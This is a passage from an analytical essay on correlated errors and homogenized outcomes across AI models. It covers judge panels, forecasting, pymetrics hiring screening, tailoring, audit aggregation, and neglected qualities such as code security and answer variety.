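All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half the wrong labels on those 51 items were "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of the full 1,000. The models seem to share a looser standard for what counts as a contradiction. That standard comes from the models rather than the questions, so this is the best evidence so far that the excess of shared errors is real. But the evidence comes from judging short sentences, and human disagreement may be a poor guide to what models find hard.

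### What a second model is worth

Kohli expresses the redundancy as a number of effective votes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2. Further judges with the same average correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. On two other sets of sentences the panel was worth 2.4 and 2.5 votes.

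Panels of ten people did about twice as well, at 4.0 to 5.8 votes. The comparison favours people because the correct label was the one most of the 100 annotators chose, so a human panel's collective answer could rarely be wrong.

The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies. The most similar were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, found a larger benefit from using different model families. Errors among its 21 judges had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. By the formula, a second judge adds 0.31 of an independent vote if it is from the same family and 0.49 if it is from another, compared with 0.39 and 0.44 in Kohli's panel. The 21 judges together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed every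 individual judge, whereas Kohli's panel was never clearly better than its best member.

Besides taking votes among models, a company might have one supplier's model review claims made by another's, and treat agreement as a sign that the claims are true. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 openly available models from five families. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to infer whether each model accepted a claim from its internal activity rather than its written answers.

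Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The first rate fell so little because correlation accounted for only part of it. Among families with more than one model, error rates alone would produce 4.9 of the 9.8 points, and correlation added the other 4.9. Pairing across families reduced the correlation part to 3.8 points, but the other part was slightly higher, at 5.1. Among pairs of similarly sized models, even that gain was no longer clear.

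Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a buyer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking that the models come from different suppliers. A second model was still useful, because disagreement between the two revealed about two-fifths of the more accurate model's mistakes.

A model that checks other models' work can also be biased. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. Each of the nine gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. This is a reason to choose a checker that makes different mistakes from the model it checks, not only one from a different company.

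#### Screening by twenty firms

Kim and colleagues used their CV ratings to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When 20 firms used different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all 20 had used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same quarter. If the firms had chosen independently at random, only about 0.3% would have got none. Using different models prevented most of the exclusion that a single model would cause, but still left out far more applicants than random choice would. Some of the excluded 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject.

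When Kim and colleagues instead fixed the number of jobs at 30 for 60 applicants, the results matched the market theory of Peng and Garg. When all firms shared one model, the people hired got employers they liked better, but firms hired fewer of the strongest candidates. Firms did best with the newest model from each company. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed that.

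*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025) tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were clearly similar but that total exclusion was rare. This need not conflict with the 20% figure, which came from firms that had the same vacancy and each turned away three quarters of applicants.

#### Forecasts

Errors are easier to identify in forecasting than in hiring, where people can dispute which candidate was best. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

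The contrast is probably exaggerated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, and every forecaster faces the same outcome. Two people who answer 50% to every question therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they work independently. A high correlation can thus reflect events that nobody could foresee. The models did share one clear fault, though. They overestimated the chance that the event would happen by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

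Spiro also looked for signs that people were absorbing the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT, the crowd's forecasts moved towards the truth, and Spiro detected no additional movement towards the models' forecasts. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, so this is weak evidence either way. The forecasters were also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models.

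#### When every model is wrong

The correlation between each pair of models does not determine how often all the models in a group fail together. For example, if three models answer four questions, two patterns of error can have the same pairwise correlations but differ in how often all three models fail on the same question.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
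| Pattern X: models that err | A | B | C | A, B and C |
| Pattern Y: models that err | none | A and B | A and C | B and C |

In both patterns, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair of models gets exactly one of the same questions wrong, so every pairwise statistic is identical. But only pattern X has a question that all three models get wrong.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this for any group of three or more models and argues that buyers should directly measure how often all the models are wrong at once. When they are, no method that selects one of their answers can be right, whether it uses voting or sends each question to the most suitable model. Chen measured this rate on up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

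| Task | Models | Questions every model missed | Best single model | Limit for any selection method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations in mathematics predicted a total-failure rate of 2.3%, less than half the observed rate. The counts are small, so the 95% interval for the observed rate is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A few mistaken answer keys would also affect that rate noticeably, given what Bradley found.

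For each multiple-choice science question, at least one model chose the right answer, but when so many models choose among a few options, one is likely to be right by luck. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions without the options, all the models missed the same 10 (12.7%). Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may understate how often models fail together in ordinary use, where they aren't given a list of possible answers.

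The gap between the last two columns of the table suggests that using different models could help. In mathematics, at least one model had the right answer 94.8% of the time, 11 points more than the best model alone. But getting that full gain requires choosing a model that is right on each question. On an easier mixture of tests, Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing, and they captured almost none of the available gain. Simple majority votes among three models were usually less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models can outvote a strong one. When the models were about equally accurate, three different ones beat repeated answers from a single one by 2.7 points on average.

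### Qualities without an answer key

All these studies compare models' answers with a correct label, a human rating or a known outcome. Developers have reason to care how their models do on these measures because customers see the results. None of the studies measures how useful a rejection letter is, and we cannot assume that their findings about accuracy also apply to the letters.

Models from different companies could be either more or less alike in how they write rejection letters than in how they do mathematics. Accurate models have to converge to some extent in mathematics, because a sum has only one right answer. A rejection letter has no single correct version, so separate developers' habits and accidents might produce more variety. But models that learned from similar text and similar graders could all have come to write the same polite, empty letters.

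Error correlation reveals little about qualities that every system consistently neglects, and it reveals even less when the null model accounts for difficulty. If every system failed to give a usable reason, the formula used by Jo and colleagues would treat that as an extremely hard item and predict that every system would fail it. There would be no excess agreement, so an omission common to the whole market would not register as monoculture.

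When a task has no answer key, models can still be compared with people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) measures agreement among models and agreement among human readers on the same scale, for a judgement that has no right answer. Earlier work had measured the two in different ways, so it was impossible to say which was higher. The same approach could show whether ten models' letters resemble one another more than ten recruiters' letters do. Somebody would still have to rate the letters to find out whether they were any good.

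### A measurement that would settle the point

A direct test would begin by scoring the neglected quality itself. Researchers could collect rejection letters for the same few hundred job applications from several deployments of one model, models from as many developers as possible, and human recruiters. People who have been through a job search would then rate each letter, without knowing its source, on whether it gave a reason they could use. The human letters are essential because, without them, if all the models left out such a reason, it would look as if nobody could provide one. Similarly, the similarity among OpenAI's models disappeared when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone.

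If some developers' models wrote good letters but the most widely used one did not, that would be evidence that sharing a model spreads the omission. If every developer's model wrote useless letters, the cause could be a shared performance measure or shared data.

The present market may also have too few developers to show how much independently built models could vary. If each such model has a 10% chance of writing decent letters by accident, as in the earlier example, there is a 35% chance that none of the models from ten developers would write them. It would take 29 developers to bring that chance below 5%.

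Researchers could avoid both problems by training a few dozen small models, some from a common base and some from scratch on separate data, and rewarding all of them only for ranking applicants well. If the models trained from scratch wrote equally useless letters, the reward would be the cause. The common base would be the cause if the models built on it wrote similar letters while the others' letters varied widely. Another group, rewarded for the letters as well, would show whether models of that size could write good ones. Small models might not behave like the large ones that employers buy, but none of the studies described here varied the shared parts and the reward separately.

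## Whether tailoring a shared system to each customer restores variety

Few institutions use a shared model unmodified. A vendor may train a separate version for each client, and a client may add its own data or instructions. In the earlier example of ten employers, a vendor that could cheaply give the council its own version would have saved the council's good letters.

Tailoring helps only if some customer wants the attribute. Most of the research on tailoring concerns who gets accepted or rejected, which every employer cares about, so it is better evidence about repeated mistakes than about the steady neglect of qualities no customer rewards.

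### The homogenization ratio

The homogenization measure that Bommasani and colleagues introduced in 2022 works for any number of deployments. If k deployments have failure rates f1, f2 and so on up to fk,

H = observed rate of systemic failure / (f1 · f2 · … · fk).

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which three companies consider the same ten excellent candidates and each wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, the rate of systemic failure is 20%. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so H, the observed rate divided by the expected rate, is 25. If the three rejected pairs don't overlap, no candidate is rejected by all three companies and H is 0, although each company is as accurate as before.

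A very high H may mean only that the systems seldom fail, because the ratio's maximum rises with accuracy. Systemic failure can't be more common than failure of the best system, so two systems that are each wrong 10% of the time can have an H of at most 10, while two that are each wrong 1% of the time can reach 100.

Very common failures cause the opposite problem. The two deployments in the earlier example sent useless letters in 98% and 97% of rejections. Their H is at most 1.02, which indicates little or no homogenization even though the omission is almost universal.

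### Shared data and shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test their component-sharing hypothesis on standard benchmarks for algorithmic fairness. Systems trained on the same data reliably had more homogeneous outcomes than systems trained on different data. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for social groups.

They also tested systems built for different tasks from one foundation model, using both images and text. Sharing the model had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how it was adapted. The lightest method, probing, leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a small classifier on its internal representations. BitFit adjusts only a small set of the model's parameters, and full fine-tuning can change all of them.

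This means that a buyer can learn little about how alike two products are from the fact that they are built on the same model. It also means that a client who sends its own records to a vendor may gain more independence than one who receives a customised product trained on everybody's records, though the experiments did not compare the two arrangements directly. The experiments also used models from 2022, which were far weaker than those employers can now buy, and customers today often adapt a model just by writing instructions for it.

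### What instructions and fine-tuning change

Later work on language models shows that small adaptations can change individual decisions. In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt tried four variations of the prompt and got somewhat different predictions from the same underlying model. Ganesh's *From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* describes the same effect in generative models, where two prompts can perform about equally well overall but give very different outputs for a particular case.

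Fine-tuning can introduce variety unintentionally. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Model Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, studied language models fine-tuned on small tables of data. Changing the random seed, or adding or deleting a few training records, could produce models that performed equally well but made conflicting predictions about the same person. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly can still disagree on up to 20% of them.

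Variation of this kind would help Juan and Alice, the two qualified candidates in Creel and Hellman's example, because a mistake in one employer's version may not recur in another's. It resembles the randomness that Creel and Hellman recommended. But nobody chose these particular differences for a reason, and an applicant may fairly object that her result depended on a random seed.

Generated text seems harder to vary. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) compared reviews written by people with reviews by two models of the time, and counted the different words in each collection. It also varied two sampling settings that control how often a model picks a less likely next word.

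| Writer | Different words, most cautious settings | Different words, most random settings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 18,900 | 33,908 |
| GPT-3.5-instruct | 15,782 | 21,059 |
| People (no settings) | 85,334 | 85,334 |

Even at the most random settings, the models used 40% and 25% as many different words as people did. Some of the extra words may have been noise, since a model that often picks unlikely words starts to write badly. The paper describes simple remedies like these, including changing the prompt, as ineffective.

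Both models are now obsolete, but the pattern has a plausible cause that customers can't change. According to the literature review in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), researchers have most consistently blamed post-training for the lack of variety in models' output. In post-training, the developer turns a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, before any customer tailors it.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a yes-or-no decision about a borderline applicant can flip when almost anything changes, while a habit of phrasing affects every sentence and survives most changes of prompt. A rejection letter is more like the phrasing case. But an employer that knows what it wants can at least ask a language model for it, and an instruction to state the main reason for each rejection takes almost no effort to write. This makes the council's problem much easier than in the ten-employer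 example, but it doesn't help people who apply to an employer that has never thought about the letters and uses whatever the model writes by default.

### One vendor's models at 156 employers

The best evidence on tailored systems in real use comes from Bommasani and colleagues' 2026 study of pymetrics. The vendor's records cover 3.4 million people who applied to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. About half of the 156 employers had annual revenues above $5 billion.

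Pymetrics scored applicants on short online games, not CVs. The games were designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 people already doing the job from those of random people in its database. The client influenced the model mainly by choosing those employees, so a bank and a warehouse could get models that selected quite different people.

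However, the clients' models used much of the same data. Applicants played 12 or 16 games, 12 of which were common to every position, and Pymetrics reused the results for any application within the next 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a headache would be assessed on those results for most of a year, whichever client they applied to.

Many positions also shared a model, since the records cover 555 models, about one for every three positions. Employers shared 42 of these models, and 142 pairs of employers had at least one model in common. An applicant to two such employers got the same score twice. Very few people applied to both employers in a pair, so these identical scores can't explain much of what the researchers found.

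Of the people who applied to four positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 10% from all four, and of those who applied to ten, it recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. The average rejection rate for a position was about 42%, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 3% would have been rejected from all four and 0.02% from all ten.

The 4% figure for ten positions represents about 21 people. Some 84% of applicants applied only once, and just 522 applied to exactly ten positions. Those 522 are also an unusual group, because anyone who finds a job early stops applying. The study counted positions rather than employers, so some of the ten applications may have gone to the same company. But the excess appeared at every number of applications the researchers examined, and it was far too large to be due to chance.

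The simulated job searches avoided some of these difficulties. To keep them realistic, the researchers drew each person's imaginary applications from models that shared some applicants with the models that person had really faced. The average applicant had 145 such models. These searches produced the figures quoted earlier, 25 applications compared with 10 under independence.

By this measure, each application to a tailored pymetrics model was worth about two-fifths of an independent one. With a single untailored model, every application after the first would have been worth nothing. Tailoring therefore restored some of the variety that sharing a vendor had removed, but applicants still had far fewer separate chances than applications.

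### Why the same people failed

Some of this overlap would exist even if every employer used its own vendor. Suppose employers decide independently, and half of all applicants have skills that most employers want. Those applicants have a 30% chance of rejection at any position, while the other half have a 70% chance.

| Positions applied to | pymetrics, observed | Independent, every applicant has a 42% risk | Independent, half have a 30% risk and half 70% |
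|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.02% | 1.4% |

The last column comes close to the observed figures without any shared algorithm. Its numbers are invented and it still falls short at ten positions, but it shows how strongly the result depends on the null model, as Jo and colleagues found for language models. The hiring study's baseline allowed for differences between positions but not between applicants. The researchers had no separate measure of the applicants' quality, so they could not say whether those rejected everywhere would have done the jobs well.

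For comparison, they used the experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent out 83,000 invented applications. Among 318 applicants with four applications each, the null model predicted that 33.3% would hear back from nobody, and the actual figure was 28.9%. Among 124 with ten applications each, it predicted 6.4%, and the actual figure was 3.2%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

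Bommasani and colleagues suggest that excess rejection may therefore be distinctive to centralised screening. The comparison is too weak to support this, partly because the invented CVs were equally appealing. The experiment also didn't send the same CV to many companies, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat CVs with the same name and certain other matching details as one person. The invented applicants all sought entry-level jobs in the United States, while the pymetrics records cover many countries and jobs up to director level.

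A better comparison would have several vendors' systems and ordinary recruiters assess the same real applicants. No such data exist, and the pymetrics study includes no experiment that could isolate the effect of sharing a system. Sarah Bana, one of its authors, told Smith in *Q&A* (2026) that the study offers no causal evidence.

Its results also concern screening, not hiring. A recommendation only put an applicant in the pool that recruiters considered, and the researchers did not know how employers used the recommendations in their final decisions. Hedden and Raghavan stress that if the number of jobs was fixed, somebody else got each job that a rejected applicant missed. The records end in 2022, before employers could have used today's language models for screening. A system based on games may also behave differently from one that reads CVs.

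### Systems that separate companies built

Hiring data can't show whether the same people would still have failed everywhere if the 156 employers had divided their business among several vendors, but Toups and colleagues examined commercial systems for simpler tasks. They used an existing audit that tested products from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu on the same eleven datasets every year from 2020 to 2022. The audit covered three companies' systems for each task.

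The table gives four of the eleven datasets. The ratios and the final column are calculated from the published error rates.

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, predicted | All three wrong, observed | H | Share of the best system's errors that all three made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in faces (EXPW) | 27.2%, 34.8%, 37.8% | 3.6% | 18.1% | 5 | 67% |
| Opinion in reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 32% |
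| Opinion in reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 | 59% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% | about 260 | 53% |

H was above 1 on every dataset. Its enormous range mostly reflects differences in accuracy, since the spoken-command systems were rarely wrong. The last column is easier to interpret. When the best system failed on a spoken command, the other two both failed too about half the time. The share was similar for the systems that read faces, which were far less accurate.

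The systems therefore weren't independent even when they came from separate companies. They might have shared training data or model designs, but Toups and colleagues couldn't check because the companies kept those details secret. The researchers calculated that differences in difficulty alone could also explain the overlap if roughly a quarter of the cases were about 3.5 times as hard as average. They consider this rather extreme, although a mixture of clear and noisy recordings might well come close.

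A smaller test in dermatology more directly supports the explanation that models fail together because some cases are hard. Two models and two dermatologists judged whether the skin lesions in 656 photographs were malignant, and biopsies provided the correct answers. The models failed together more often than chance predicted on photographs that both dermatologists got wrong, but not on those that both got right. The dermatologists also agreed with each other, rightly or wrongly, more than the models did, so replacing shared software with separate human experts would not have guaranteed variety.

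For the darkest skin, the two models were both wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, while for the lightest skin they were both wrong 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind, so difficulty for people does not seem to fully explain the models' shared errors. A shared weakness, such as too few training photographs of dark skin, seems more likely here, though the researchers did not test for one.

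Toups and colleagues also asked whether improving one system helped the people whom every system had failed. When a system improved, on average 27% of the errors it could have corrected were cases that the other two systems also got wrong, but those cases made up only 10% of the errors it did correct. When Amazon's system improved on the WAIMAI reviews between 2020 and 2021, it corrected 78 errors that all three systems had made. It also made 78 new errors on reviews that the other two already got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three got wrong did not fall.

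This is partly what we would expect if the cases everyone fails are hard. But the companies also had little reason to seek them out. Customers reward a gain in average accuracy the same way whether it helps people a rival already serves or people nobody serves. A company may not even know which cases the others fail. Tailoring doesn't change what customers reward, because each customer would judge its own version by its own average accuracy.

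### What the pooled audits missed

Tailoring also makes a system harder to check, because a vendor may have hundreds of versions to audit. Pymetrics had published audits that combined the results for many positions and employers and reported no serious racial bias. Bommasani and colleagues found much the same when they combined their own data. Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The rate for Black applicants was about nine-tenths of the rate for white applicants, well above the four-fifths threshold that American regulators use.

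An overall rate can hide large differences between jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and the same numbers apply for a finance job. The warehouse model recommends 75 of the Black applicants and 50 of the white applicants, while the finance model recommends 30 and 60. Across both jobs, the rates are nearly equal, at 52.5% for Black applicants and 55% for white applicants. Yet Black applicants for the finance job are half as likely to be recommended as white applicants, and the higher rate for Black applicants at the warehouse doesn't help them.

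When the researchers examined each position separately, as American guidelines on employment discrimination do, they found disparities that had disappeared in the totals.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions below the four-fifths threshold | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group who applied to at least one such position | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to such positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
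| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the highest rate there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The true totals are probably higher. More than 60% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups in the analysis, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. A result below the threshold can justify an investigation but does not by itself prove illegal discrimination. Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment, according to *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

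Bana guesses that these disparities arose because behaviour in the games acted as a stand-in for race, and she points out that risk-taking can look very different in a person who has known poverty. Tailoring may also have contributed. Pymetrics trained each model on a client's existing staff, so a client with few Black employees may have supplied examples that favoured other groups. If so, the variety that tailoring restored came partly from differences in employers' past hiring. The disparities arose even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it.

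Bias also received unusually close scrutiny. The law defines a threshold for it, buyers ask about it, and the vendor published audits of it. The audits still missed the problem because they averaged results at the wrong level. New York City may have encouraged this, since the official guidance on its hiring-algorithm law appears to tell auditors to merge data from different employers. Outside researchers found the problem only after a rare agreement gave them access to four years of records.

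None of these protections apply to the usefulness of a rejection letter. If a vendor like pymetrics also wrote the letters, a client's choice of model employees would change who received one but not its contents. Tailoring changes only the qualities that somebody has thought to adjust, so 156 clients could have many different models and all send the same unhelpful letter. Researchers might not discover this even with full access to the vendor's files. The pymetrics records contain scores, dates, positions and applicants' descriptions of themselves, none of which would show whether a rejected applicant had learned anything useful.

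Averages can hide good exceptions as well as bad ones. Suppose rejected applicants rate the letters from 50 tailored deployments. They give 49 deployments 1 out of 10 and give 9 to the last, whose manager happened to ask for proper explanations. The vendor's average is 1.16, which looks like uniform failure. Only auditing each deployment separately would find the one employer whose letters the others could copy.

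## Which valued qualities many AI deployments already neglect

Nobody has measured how useful real rejection letters are, but researchers have measured several other qualities that customers may not reward. A quality is a convincing case of neglect if people value it, the usual performance measures leave it out, it is poor across many deployments, and it lags behind either the qualities that customers do reward or what people achieve at the same task. Without the last condition, a quality that is merely hard to achieve could look neglected.

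The best-studied candidates for neglect are the security of AI-written code, the variety of models' answers, the admission of uncertainty, and the effect of flattering advice on people outside the conversation.

### Code that works but is not secure

People who depend on software value its security, but a program can do everything its user asked for and still let an attacker in. AI now writes a lot of software. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that includes secure code generation, puts the AI-written share of Google's new code at about 50% by early 2026.

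In BaxBench, a test from 2025, a model writes the server side of a web application in each of 392 tasks. Researchers check whether each program works and then attack it. In the original results, attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) reran the test on thirteen models current in October 2026. The closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, wrote programs that both worked and withstood attack in 56% to 59% of tasks. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in 40% to 52%.

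In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive versions of each, to see the trend over model generations. They used CWEval, a set of 119 short programming tasks that involve a security risk but never mention security. Each model attempted every task 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs. One set of tests checked whether each program worked, and another fed it an attacker's input.

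Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every model family had reduced this share on at least one of the study's measures, but none had eliminated it. For Google's models, it hardly changed when each model had a single attempt, though that result understates Google's progress.

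| Model | Programs that worked | Worked but insecure | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 69% | about 31% | about 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 94% | 28% | about 30% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. The newer model's working programs are much more likely to be secure, but it also writes more of them, so the number of insecure ones stays about the same.

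Results are worse on larger jobs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a test called SusVibes from 186 features of real open-source projects. The best system, which paired Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet with a framework for editing and running code, produced a working feature in 57.0% of tasks but a working, secure one in only 11.8%, a gap of 45 percentage points. The gap was still large, at 38 to 44 points, in Kadam's tests of the frontier models of October 2026, though the two studies used different set-ups and so don't show a precise trend.

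The security of AI-written code therefore lags well behind its functionality, but it is less clear that AI-written code is less secure than what programmers write. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human developers had first written insecurely and later repaired, so the developers' first attempts would all have failed the security tests. In an experiment cited in Kadam's review, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure, but the assistant was much weaker than current models.

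#### Why the precautions are missing

Developers have had little commercial reason to put security first. Santos de Moura and colleagues note that the leaderboards customers use to choose a coding model rank models mainly by functional tests. This has begun to change. Kadam lists SusVibes, a security test, among the tests reported most in model releases and on independent leaderboards in 2026.

It is too early to credit the new measurements with any improvement. OpenAI's largest gain on CWEval, which narrowed the gap by about 20 points, came between GPT-4o and GPT-5, before SusVibes existed. The version after GPT-5 did not narrow the gap further. Some of the improvement may be a by-product of general ability. Across Kadam's thirteen models, success in programming contests correlated at 0.95 with the secure score on CWEval and at 0.97 with the one on BaxBench. That is partly automatic, because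 a program that doesn't work can't count as secure on either test. But stronger models' code also drew fewer security warnings per thousand lines, a measure that doesn't depend on whether the code works. This fits the case in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory in which effort on a rewarded task makes an unrewarded one easier.

If models leave out a precaution only because nobody asked for it, asking should help, and on CWEval it does. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that a plain instruction to write secure code narrowed the gap across six models with no material loss of function. On SusVibes, however, Zhao and colleagues told the best system exactly which type of weakness to avoid, and the share of its features that were both working and secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%. The models seem to omit precautions they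 are able to take in short functions, but in large projects they may often be unable to take them, which a better incentive would not fix straight away.

Nearly every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested still had two weaknesses. One is log injection, in which a program copies a user's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge an entry. The other is a similar mistake in the headers of web pages. The researchers call this a blind spot of the whole field, because developers had trained the seven families independently. But the families probably learned from much of the same public code. Habits common in that code, including precautions that no developer rewarded, could therefore appear in all of them without any shared model.

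Other weaknesses depend on the model. OpenAI's newest models avoid XPath injection, in which a user's text changes the meaning of a database query, while DeepSeek's newest models and Google's flagship still fail to avoid it most of the time. New versions can also bring weaknesses back. The latest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treat a user's search text as a pattern, whereas earlier versions searched for the exact text. This is more powerful, but an attacker can write a pattern that ties up the computer.

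The most hopeful result concerns digital signatures. A program that checks a signature should fix in advance which algorithm it will accept. Among the models' working programs, 73% of those written in Go failed to do this properly, compared with 4% of those in Python. The usual Python library does not run unless the programmer names an algorithm, so almost every model named one. A shared library thus spread a precaution to programs whose users had not asked for it.

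#### Speed and ease of maintenance

Maintainability is a borderline case. Programmers care a great deal about whether they can read and change code later, and ordinary functional tests don't measure this. But maintainability has improved as models have become more capable. In Kadam's comparison, stronger models' code drew far fewer maintainability warnings, and models lost only 1 to 8 points for poor quality on a test called FrontierCode, compared with 38 to 44 points for insecurity on SusVibes. Still, one study in Kadam's review found agents' code 2.3 times as verbose as human code in 473 open-source projects.

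The speed of model-written code has not improved in the same way. On two tests that score how fast a model's ordinary solutions run, speed correlated only weakly with ability (0.22 and 0.15). On two larger tests, in which an agent has to make existing software faster, the correlations were 0.95 and 0.98. The tests differ in other ways too, but the simplest explanation is that stronger models can write faster code but usually do so only when the task calls for it.

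Speed is also the quality that researchers have studied most, as the target of 335 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review. Publishing measurements has apparently not been enough to improve speed by default, presumably because developers also need buyers who care about the result. Many buyers may not care, because a fraction of a second makes no difference in most programs. Speed therefore counts as a valued quality only where programs are slow or costly to run.

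### Variety of answers

A person who asks for a metaphor about time and gets "time is a river" may be satisfied. Any loss appears only when millions of people get the same line. User ratings of single answers cannot measure that loss, so developers can easily overlook variety across users.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave 25 models this metaphor request 50 times each and described the results as two main clusters, rivers and weavers. More generally, it found that answers to the same question were very similar, whether they came from one model or several. It measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, and treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence.

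Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this evidence in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using the original data and 9,000 new answers. They object mainly to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same question with answers to unrelated questions, which naturally have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

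| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different questions | about 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| Same question, all pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* | about 61% |

The true excess is a factor of two or three rather than a thousand. Much of the apparent uniformity comes from answering the same question in the same style.

The re-analysis still found much repetition. Across 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80.5% of the answers about time used a river metaphor. The figure was 90.2% in a set of answers, supplied by Jiang and colleagues, from 43 older open-weight models. The weaver, supposedly the second cluster, appeared in 3.3% of that older set. The difference between the river figures isn't evidence of a trend, because the two groups share no models and the requests were worded slightly differently. Time was also one of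 the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

The hardest condition to establish is that models lag behind people. People have long compared time to a river, and a thousand of them might do it about as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid volunteers but dropped it after they began to suspect that AI had written most of the submissions. People used a wider vocabulary in the counts described earlier, but that doesn't guarantee more ideas.

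Customers can get somewhat more variety by asking for it. Telling the model to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, cut the most common idea's share of the answers from 48% to about 35%. That figure excludes answers with no clear single idea, which roughly doubled. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were any good. A developer could add such wording behind the scenes for very little money, but a customer who asks only once would hardly notice the difference.

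One measure in the re-analysis roughly counts the independent ways in which a set of answers varies. It averaged 17 within a single model and 44 when the researchers pooled all 15. These figures alone don't show whether people would get more variety by using different models, because the pool contained 750 answers and each model only 50. More answers would raise the number even if the models were identical. A fair comparison would use 50 answers from one model and 50 drawn from all 15.

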